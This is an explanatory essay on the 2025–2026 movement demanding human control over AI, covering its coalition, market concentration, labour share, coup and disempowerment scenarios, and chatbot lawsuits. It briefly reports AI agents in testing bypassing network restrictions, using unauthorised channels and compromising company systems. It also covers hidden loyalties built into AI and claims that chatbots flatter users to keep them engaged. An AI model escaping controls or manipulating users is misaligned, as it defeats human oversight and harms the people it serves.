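# Public demands for human control over AI, and the movements against concentrated power

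## What is being demanded, and by whom

On 4 March 2026 a coalition of American conservatives, progressives, trade unions and religious groups published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of 33 principles for the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the governments that might restrain them. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a White House adviser in Donald Trump's first term, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the progressive advocacy group Public Citizen and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that they presented the declaration as a pushback against what they called Silicon Valley's reckless deployment of AI.

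The Declaration is the best-known shared statement of a wider movement. In 2025 and 2026 politicians, unions, churches and residents' groups, most of them in the United States, began to demand that people remain in control of AI systems and that a few companies not gain excessive economic and political power through them. The Declaration's organisers call this the pro-human movement.

Bannon and the teachers' union oppose each other on public schools, immigration and Trump, but both signed. So did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster who spent years attacking the Obama administration. Earlier public warnings about AI had come mostly from researchers, in open letters. This time teachers, actors and pastors signed alongside them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that coordinated the text, called the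 breadth striking in a polarised country. However, the institute had worked on AI risk since 2014 and had just launched an advertising campaign worth up to $8 million. The list of names is much better evidence of what a well-funded organiser could assemble than of what the members of these unions and churches think.

### The parties

The movement mainly targets a few companies: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. They do not act as a bloc. Mickle's *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (New York Times, spring 2026) reports that the industry has put hundreds of millions of dollars into super PACs that target politicians who question AI. (Super PACs are American political committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.) Yet in September 2026 the leaders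 of Anthropic and OpenAI themselves called for slower development so that people could keep the technology under control, according to WKNO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage*. Trump replied that the warnings were exaggerated. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, supported some guardrails but said that companies, not Congress, should police safety.

The populist critics come from both ends of American politics. On the right, Bannon and Beck have large conservative audiences, and Amy Kremer, a former leader of the Tea Party movement, chairs a group called Humans First. On the left, the most prominent is Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, who wants Congress to ban the development of AI more capable than people. Sanders and Bannon both spoke at a "Pro-Human Assembly" that the Future of Life Institute organised in Washington on 15 September 2026.

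Trade unions approach the subject through work, asking who decides when an employer brings in AI and who bears the burden. The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, endorsed the spirit of the Declaration and attached its own statement. Its leaders wrote that work is essential to human dignity and that nobody should concede that AI adoption is inevitable.

Religious participants range from the Vatican to individual congregations. Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals endorsed the Declaration. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed him and Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, among the September speakers. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, took up the issue after hearing that a friend's relationship with an AI companion had nearly destroyed a marriage. He has since spoken about AI at other churches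 and says he wants "common-sense regulation".

Local opponents of data centres often start with no interest in AI. Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, told Mickle that they did not know what a data centre was until officials approved one 300 yards from their home. When he learned that it would use more than four million gallons of water a day, Bart Snyder sued and funded a campaign to unseat three county officials. The Snyders call themselves hard-core Republicans and say they will now work with anyone who opposes data centres.

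The AI safety organisations are the oldest participants, and employ researchers and campaigners who try to reduce the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. They include the Future of Life Institute; the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit; and PauseAI, which seeks to halt the development of advanced AI and organises through local groups. Several have ties to effective altruism, a philosophy of using evidence and calculation to do the most good. They overlap with the populists more than the labels suggest. Humans First, for example, began as an offshoot of the Center for AI Safety.

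### Superintelligence, control and data centres

In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the systems controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The statement defines superintelligence roughly as AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar, describing AI that can outperform all humans at *most* mental tasks. The difference would matter a good deal in a law, since a system could meet the lower bar well before the higher one.

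Company leaders also use the word "superintelligence" for something they hope to build. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), by the head of Microsoft's AI division, describes artificial general intelligence as AI that matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond it. Suleyman has also signed the Declaration, which includes the same conditional ban. A person can hold both positions only by relying heavily on the condition that safety comes first. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people might lose control of it.

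Loss of control is the danger that AI systems act against human wishes and that nobody can stop or correct them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts, defines it more strictly as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. The systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. The experts disagree about how likely this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but newer evidence has appeared since. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause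 on advanced AI* describes an incident of July 2026 in which AI agents under internal testing bypassed network restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The safety report concentrates on cases in which AI systems actively undermine oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control more widely, to include people passively ceding it. This definition fits the pro-human movement better, because a union official or a bishop who talks about losing control usually has in mind employers, schools and public offices that hand over one decision after another to AI until nobody can easily take them back.

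Human control is people's authority and practical ability to understand, direct, override and shut down AI systems. The Declaration defines it in nearly these terms, as "authority and capacity", and both are necessary. A clerk who must approve a thousand automated decisions a day has the authority to refuse any of them but too little time to assess them properly. An engineer whose employer forbids switching a system off lacks the authority to do so, even if they are able to.

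The harder question is which humans should have control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject seldom define control before discussing its loss. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. An off switch provides only the means to intervene, and is of little use to operators who cannot tell that something has gone wrong. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues also argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it. If a company's executives had perfect command of a very powerful AI system, for example, there would be no loss of control in the safety researchers' sense, but the concentration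 of power that the populists fear could be complete. Meeting one of the movement's two demands therefore does not ensure that the other is met, and people who all ask for "human control" may want quite different things.

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses many computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. AI companies use data centres to train their systems and run them for customers. Most of the AI industry is hard for ordinary people to influence, but a data centre needs land, electricity, often a great deal of water, and usually permission from local officials, which gives its neighbours a chance to object.

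### Populism and the anti-monopoly tradition

Political scientists use the word "populist" as a description, though it is often an insult elsewhere. Many follow the Dutch scholar Cas Mudde, whose *Populism in Europe* defines populism as a "thin-centred" ideology that divides society into two homogeneous and hostile groups, the pure people and the corrupt elite, and holds that politics should express the general will of the people. A thin-centred ideology contains little policy of its own and attaches itself to a fuller one, such as socialism or nationalism, so Sanders and Bannon can both be populists. At the September assembly, Bannon used language that Sanders could also have used, saying that citizens would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026).

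Much of the coalition fits the definition of populism poorly. An archbishop or a professor of computer science does not normally believe that the people are pure and the elite corrupt. The demand on superintelligence is also only partly populist. Its requirement of public buy-in appeals to something like the general will, but its requirement of scientific consensus gives a veto to experts, whom populists often distrust.

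The older American anti-monopoly tradition is at least as useful for understanding the complaint about power. It treats large private power as a political danger as well as an economic one. Senator John Sherman, arguing for the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, said that a country which would not endure a king in politics should not endure one over the necessities of life. In 1892 the People's Party, from which American populism takes its name, called for public ownership of the railways. Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice from 1916 to 1939, argued that very large firms threatened self-government even where they were efficient. From the late 1970s judges narrowed antitrust law towards a single test, whether consumers are worse off, which in practice mostly meant whether prices rose. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, tried to revive the broader view,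 and some Republicans, including JD Vance, praised her.

A free chatbot looks harmless if judged by price. On Brandeis's view, it matters more that its owner may come to influence what millions of people read, how they work and which candidates have money. His tradition does not settle what to do about this. Breaking up companies spreads power out, while public ownership moves it to the state. Gil Durán, a critic of the technology industry interviewed in Truthout's *The Fight Against Big Tech’s AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms*, wants the federal government to direct AI development. A conservative who distrusts Washington as much as Silicon Valley would probably not consider that an improvement.

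### Frames

Sociologists can describe this sort of agreement and disagreement using frames, the ways movements present an issue. In 1988, David Snow and Robert Benford divided framing into three parts: a diagnosis of what is wrong and who is to blame, a remedy, and a call to act that gives people a reason to join.

The press release *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), issued the day the Declaration appeared, quotes Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, as saying that AI companies had already rushed out systems that harmed children, and that they were poised to eliminate jobs and concentrate "extraordinary power within a handful of billionaires and their machines". The prohibition on superintelligence is meant as a remedy. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the British campaign group Pull the Plug invited supporters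 to gather outside the BBC in London on 5 December 2026 and march in a climate, anti-racist, trade union or student bloc. The organisers argued that governments and technology companies should not decide about AI alone.

Critics of AI who agree on the problem sometimes disagree about what to do. In September Sanders and Bannon both blamed AI billionaires for moving too fast, but Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American technology altogether. Sanders also looked to Congress for action, whereas Bannon preferred that Trump use executive power (Shepard and Birnbaum, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, 2026). Critics also differ on what the problem is. At PauseAI UK's London march in November, protesters told reporters that they feared human extinction. At Pull the Plug's march two weeks later, a bookkeeper named Jacqueline complained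 of lost jobs, damaged farmland and wealth "concentrated at the top" (ETV Bharat, *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London*, 2026).

### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of the most advanced systems for at least six months.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.
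- **1 July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.
- **22 October 2025:** Bannon, Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton join a call to prohibit superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports.
- **4 March 2026:** The coalition publishes the Pro-Human AI Declaration.
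- **July 2026:** A Vatican gathering produces the Rome Declaration, an appeal that Religion Watch's *On/File* links to Pope Leo XIV's defence of the human person against machine power.
- **12–13 September 2026:** Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI call for slower AI development.
- **15 September 2026:** Sanders and Bannon speak at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington.
- **3 November 2026:** Americans vote in the midterm elections.
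- **21 November 2026:** Roughly 1,000 people join PauseAI UK's march in London, by ETV Bharat's count.
- **5 December 2026:** Hundreds join Pull the Plug's march to Downing Street, according to News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

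## How AI could concentrate power

People who warn that AI concentrates power usually make one of five arguments. The cost of computing may leave only a few companies able to compete. Automation may weaken workers and shrink their share of national income. The owners of AI companies may use their wealth to shape the rules. A government that no longer needs soldiers, officials or taxpayers may escape the checks those people place on it. Or power may pass from people to the AI systems themselves. Each argument has several steps, and one can fail while the others hold. For example, AI could become cheap and widely available and still leave workers with less leverage.

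### The cost of computing

A company that wants to train a leading AI model must pay for specialised chips, electricity, buildings and engineers before it knows whether anyone will buy the result. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how an early advantage grows. More computing power produces better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more computing power. Rich companies can also reserve scarce chips years ahead.

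Some of these companies control several stages of the business. A company that rents out computing power through its own cloud platform can keep scarce processors for itself and build its own model into software that people already use. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), such a company may also supply, invest in and compete with the same start-up. Contributors to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that consulted 272 experts, expected established companies to squeeze new laboratories through exclusive supply deals, bundling, patent lawsuits and influence over technical standards.

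The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that expensive training leaves few competitors. Using a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper, small models keep improving, and a newcomer can rent computing power instead of buying it. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. No provider had as much as a fifth of usage on OpenRouter. These figures cover only one platform, though, and exclude people who use ChatGPT directly.

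Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), said at Yale University in November 2026 that AI might become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", as the internet did, or might enrich the owners of a few winning companies, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality* quotes him as saying that vigorous competition had so far kept access fairly broad, and that small businesses could do much of their work with less advanced models.

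Falling prices are good evidence against a lasting monopoly on ordinary AI services, so the AI an accountant's office uses probably won't be monopolized for long. They are much weaker evidence against a lasting lead at the frontier. That lead could matter in cyberattacks, military planning and AI research, where the advantage may go to whoever has the best system, however cheap last year's has become.

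### A worked example: the cloud market

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of the market. A monopolist scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal companies score 10 × 10² = 1,000. American agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives the research firm Synergy's estimates of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure from July to September 2026.

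| Provider | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 16% | 256 |
| Oracle | 4% | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave, Salesforce | 2% each | 12 |
| Twelve others | about 1% each | 12 |
| **Total** | **about 90%** | **1,358** |

Many small providers share the remaining tenth of the market and would add only a few points. Dividing 10,000 by 1,358 gives about 7.4, so the market is as concentrated as one with seven or eight companies of equal size. The 1,358 figure is well under the 1,800 line.

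The cloud market has also become slightly less concentrated. A year earlier, the three leaders held 29, 20 and 13 per cent, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The sum of their squared shares has since fallen from 1,410 to 1,293. Amazon has led for more than a decade, but it lost three points in the year while Google gained three, and SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge or disappear. Akimitsu calculates a still lower concentration index for the use of AI models, about 1,150, from the OpenRouter data.

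A populist could fairly reply that this is the wrong market to measure. Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises steeply towards the physical inputs. One firm supplies about 86 per cent of the specialised AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, giving that market an index of 8,100. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives its market the maximum index. Measured concentration also depends on whether developers are grouped by company or by country. When Akimitsu groups the developers of leading models by country, the index rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

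The index also doesn't measure the size of companies. Three equal bakeries in a small town would score 3,333, far more than the cloud industry, but they would have far less political influence. Revenue probably matters more than market share for that influence. Amazon's share of the cloud market fell over the year, but its cloud revenue rose by 39 per cent, to $46 billion in a single quarter.

Finally, the calculation treats every company as independent. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic. Companies with no such ties can still lobby together on a law that affects them all. An index of 1,358 is some evidence that cloud customers can switch providers, but very weak evidence about whether seven or eight companies could together get the law they want.

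### Wages and bargaining power

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In American businesses outside farming, it fell from 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026, according to Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It then fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. On a separate measure that covers the whole economy, pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of income in the third quarter of 2026, and Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

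The argument about AI is that employers can use it to do work they used to pay people for, so some people lose their jobs and others can no longer push for a rise, because the employer could use AI instead. Income would then move from people who work to people who own companies and shares. Ownership is very unequal. Barr said that the richest tenth of American households hold nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth, and the bottom half hold 2 per cent.

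The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish two effects of automation on the demand for labour. It displaces workers from existing tasks, which lowers demand, but it also raises output and creates new tasks in which people still do better than machines, which increases demand. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises their study of industrial robots in the United States, which found that one more robot for every thousand workers cut the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. The displacement effect was larger in that case, but industrial robots are only a rough guide to how language models will affect office work.

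AI cannot explain most of the fall in the labour share. Since 2010 the share has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 per cent, so most of the drop came before modern AI existed. Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026) traces the trend back fifty years and lists corporate consolidation, tariff-linked price rises and the AI boom as possible causes. Common Dreams adds globalisation and the decline of unions. Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, although he saw signs that AI was already replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors.

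Labour's future share of income depends heavily on how many new tasks appear. In the model from *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the share ends at about 40 per cent if automation creates no new work for people and at about 60 per cent if new tasks fully replace the lost ones. Nobody knows which result will prove closer, and the gap between them is larger than the decline in labour's share since 1960.

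A smaller labour share, the portion of output paid to workers, need not mean lower pay. The average wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If a worker produces $100 an hour and receives 60 per cent, the wage is $60. If automation then raises output to $120 and lowers the share to 55 per cent, the wage rises to $66. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that the share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve industrialised countries they examined, so more automation should raise wages there.

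Autor and Kausik's proof assumes a competitive economy. People who expect a few AI companies to dominate reject that assumption, so the two sides disagree partly about market power and partly about automation. Autor and Kausik also expect automation-driven shifts in the labour share to cause significant social and political problems. Better-paid workers still have little leverage if employers can easily replace them, and the argument about power depends on that leverage.

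### Money and the rules

AI companies have a great deal to gain or lose from laws on copyright, safety, liability, mergers and electricity. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that market power gives a company the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can use to protect its market. Acemoglu and James Robinson have used a formal model to show how an elite can respond to democratic reform by spending more on informal influence, so that changing the institutions does not change the results.

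Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the same loop to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that companies that gain from replacing people with AI will use their growing wealth to make law and public opinion friendlier to replacement, which will make them wealthier still.

Wealth does not always turn into favourable laws, however. AI companies compete and disagree about regulation, and legislators need votes as well as donations. The Senate almost unanimously refused to block state AI laws in 2025, and Reuters reports that a backlash against the AI build-out partly decided the midterm elections of November 2026, despite the industry's campaign spending. But industry money faces the most opposition in votes on well-known bills. Few voters follow the drafting of a technical standard or a procurement contract, and the companies often know more about the subject than the officials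 they deal with.

### Rulers who no longer need people

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI able to do nearly all work would remove the reasons governments and companies have for treating people well. Governments gain by building schools because educated, healthy citizens earn more and pay more tax. Companies gain by paying skilled workers properly because those workers can leave. With such AI, revenue would come from AI companies and their customers. Money spent on schools would no longer bring a return, ordinary people would lose the income that gives their demands weight, and powerful people could safely ignore them.

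The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that lives on oil does not need productive taxpayers. Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money.

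The comparison also shows that these incentives don't fully determine how a government treats its citizens. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine attribute Oman's welfare spending to its rulers' fear of revolt. Norway, another of their examples, draws about 30 per cent of state revenue from oil and has put the proceeds into a public fund worth more than $300,000 for each citizen. But they argue that Norway was a stable, well-run democracy before it found oil, that few countries are, and that AI surveillance and drones would let an autocrat put down the kind of revolt Oman's rulers feared.

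This defence is persuasive for dictatorships. It is weaker for the rich democracies where the movement is strongest, because research that Drago and Laine cite finds that countries with fairly strong democracies before an oil discovery avoided the damage. Drago and Laine say their prediction is coming true if governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies as Norway or Saudi Arabia relies on oil. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue.

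Soldiers and officials restrain rulers more directly than taxpayers do. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power, and the attempt collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published in 2025 by the research institute Forethought, examines what happens when leaders no longer need the cooperation of troops. Davidson also set out the argument in a long AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

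They worry most that a head of government could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey him personally, replacing people who might have refused an illegal order. A company executive or engineer might also build hidden loyalties into AI systems that the armed forces later adopt. Or a small group might keep for itself AI that plans, hacks and designs weapons far better than anyone else's. They want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditors to search for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the strongest systems.

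A would-be dictator must replace a lot of people, some of whom do physical work. If an army's planning is automated but its mechanics and drivers are human, they can still refuse to move it. Opponents may also have good AI, including systems that detect the plot. The danger is greatest if robots and military AI improve fast, one group is far ahead, and the law has not caught up.

### Power passing to the AI systems

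Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment", a future in which even the owners of AI lose control. They argue this could happen without a machine rebellion or a sudden leap in AI ability.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people moderately well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than people, a company that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to one that does not. Schools and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, so fewer people are able to take the work back. If this continues long enough, strikes no longer put pressure on anyone, consumer spending is a small part of demand, and officials depend on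 systems they can't understand.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps on a public income, but decide less and less about what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until some people cannot afford necessities. The paper describes human extinction as a possible result and says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

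One objection to the idea that AI systems themselves will gain power is that someone has to own them and receive the profits, so power would collect with the owners. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI will work too fast, and on too large a scale, for owners to supervise it, and that some systems may in effect own themselves. This reply assumes that owners will be very inattentive. A chief executive who cannot check every decision can still notice falling profits and switch suppliers, although that becomes harder when every supplier works in the same way.

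*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people steadily lose influence. There is some reason to doubt this, because people who are losing their jobs and their say have strong reasons to interrupt AI's progress, and they would still have votes and wages when they began to resist. However, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressures reinforce one another, since economic power buys political influence and both shape public opinion. Their case therefore depends on how quickly people notice their loss of influence and how hard it is to reverse by then, and we can't learn either from the history of earlier automation.

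Not all economists who worry about power go this far. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) complains that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed political and economic risks. His worry is closer to the unions', and he also thinks AI might bring abundance and unprecedented human freedom.

### Does regulation concentrate power too?

The Declaration's signatories want governments to act, but critics argue that enforcing licences, bans or treaties would concentrate power in the largest companies or in the state.

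The charge against companies is usually called regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate committee for an agency to license the most capable models. OpenAI could easily pay for the lawyers and safety tests a licence would require, but a new competitor might not be able to. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) lists such rules among the ordinary causes of concentration in AI, as "regulatory moats that inadvertently favour scale".

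Capture can happen even when the public is sincere. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because the laws closed their competitors. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, applied the comparison to AI regulation in 2023. The comparison is uncomfortable for the movement, which has sincere supporters, because the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown in September 2026.

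Lawmakers can reduce the problem by making duties depend on company size. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, puts its heaviest obligations on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so almost no start-ups face them. A licence benefits the companies that hold it, whereas a ban on superintelligence gives no company permission to build it, and the companies closest to succeeding lose the most. Even so, a ban could protect today's leaders by preventing anyone from overtaking them with a much better system.

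The objection about the state is harder to answer, because a government able to inspect every large data centre and decide who may train a model could favour its friends, punish its critics, or keep the best systems for its own army. An international body would need similar powers and would be less directly accountable to voters. Either could lead to the situation Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, in which a single group has exclusive access to the strongest AI.

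Supporters of regulation reply that voters and courts can restrain a government, while almost nobody outside a company can restrain its executives. This reply is strong today, but it grows weaker if Drago and Laine are right that AI will make governments less dependent on their citizens. Anyone who accepts their argument should want the law that limits companies to limit government use of AI too.

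Enforcement might also be narrower than critics fear. Akimitsu's measurements show that chip supply is concentrated, so inspectors could track a few manufacturers and very large computing sites and leave ordinary users alone. Akimitsu also cites researchers who find that computing power is easy to detect, count and withhold. This approach works only while dangerous systems need enormous sites. If cheaper methods let a small office train them, a ban would require much more intrusive surveillance or stop working. The most important companies are in Taiwan and the Netherlands, so a few governments would hold most of the leverage.

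Drago and Laine would rather avoid central control. In *The Intelligence Curse* they propose building defences against AI catastrophes, spreading AI that helps people do their work instead of replacing them, and making democratic institutions more responsive. Open-weight models could help spread AI, but *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* warns that they do not spread much power by themselves, because the owners of the computers still decide who can run and examine the models. Public computing centres that offer only closed commercial models would likewise let the centres' managers control access. The paper favours combining open models with public computing, for example in cooperatives that must provide open models.

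But once thousands of people have copied an open model, no developer or government can recall it or switch it off, even if it turns out to be dangerous. This gives people who mainly want an off switch good reason to want fewer open models, while people who mainly fear concentrated power have good reason to want more.

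## The charge that Silicon Valley deploys AI recklessly

The charge of recklessness needs its own evidence, because a company's power doesn't show whether it is careless. Character.AI, the defendant in the first widely reported lawsuit over a chatbot and a teenager's death, was a start-up that has since gone bankrupt.

In the press release for the Declaration, Anthony Aguirre called the pro-human movement "an immune response to Silicon Valley's reckless race-to-replace humans". On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he discussed companies' races to capture people's attention, win their emotional attachment, automate their work and build superintelligence.

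The slogan that Silicon Valley deploys AI recklessly contains at least four claims that evidence can support or undermine: that companies released products that harmed children, that they go back on their own safety commitments, that competition makes them move faster than they think is safe, and that they resist rules that would bind them.

### What "reckless" requires

Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on for their criminal law, people act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Someone who should have noticed the risk but did not is merely negligent.

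A reckless person knows of a risk and takes it without a good enough reason, but need not be malicious. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient knows that the operation may kill, but isn't reckless, because the patient would probably die without it. Recklessness doesn't depend on whether harm results. A driver who races past a school is reckless even if no child steps into the road.

### Chatbots and teenagers

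Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after forming a deep attachment to chatbots on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. She alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. In January 2026 the defendants settled her case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026). Duffy could not obtain the terms. No jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

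Most of the other suits concern ChatGPT. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged their son to take his own life. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. The company also blamed his "misuse" of the product, because its terms of service forbid users to ask about self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, answered that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

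The Raine case is now one of a large group. A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits at the end of January 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The litigation could last years.

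State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. They further allege that OpenAI's models flatter users and imitate human emotion to keep them engaged, an accusation they borrowed from their earlier cases against social media companies.

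These cases will probably not settle whether the companies were reckless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely mostly on strict product liability and negligence. A maker can be strictly liable for a defective product however careful it was, and negligence requires only a lack of reasonable care, so the families could win without showing that anyone at OpenAI knowingly took an unjustified risk. They could also lose for reasons that have little to do with OpenAI's conduct. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI has argued, in suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, that ChatGPT is not a product. Causation is also hard to prove, because many people who die by suicide were already at risk.

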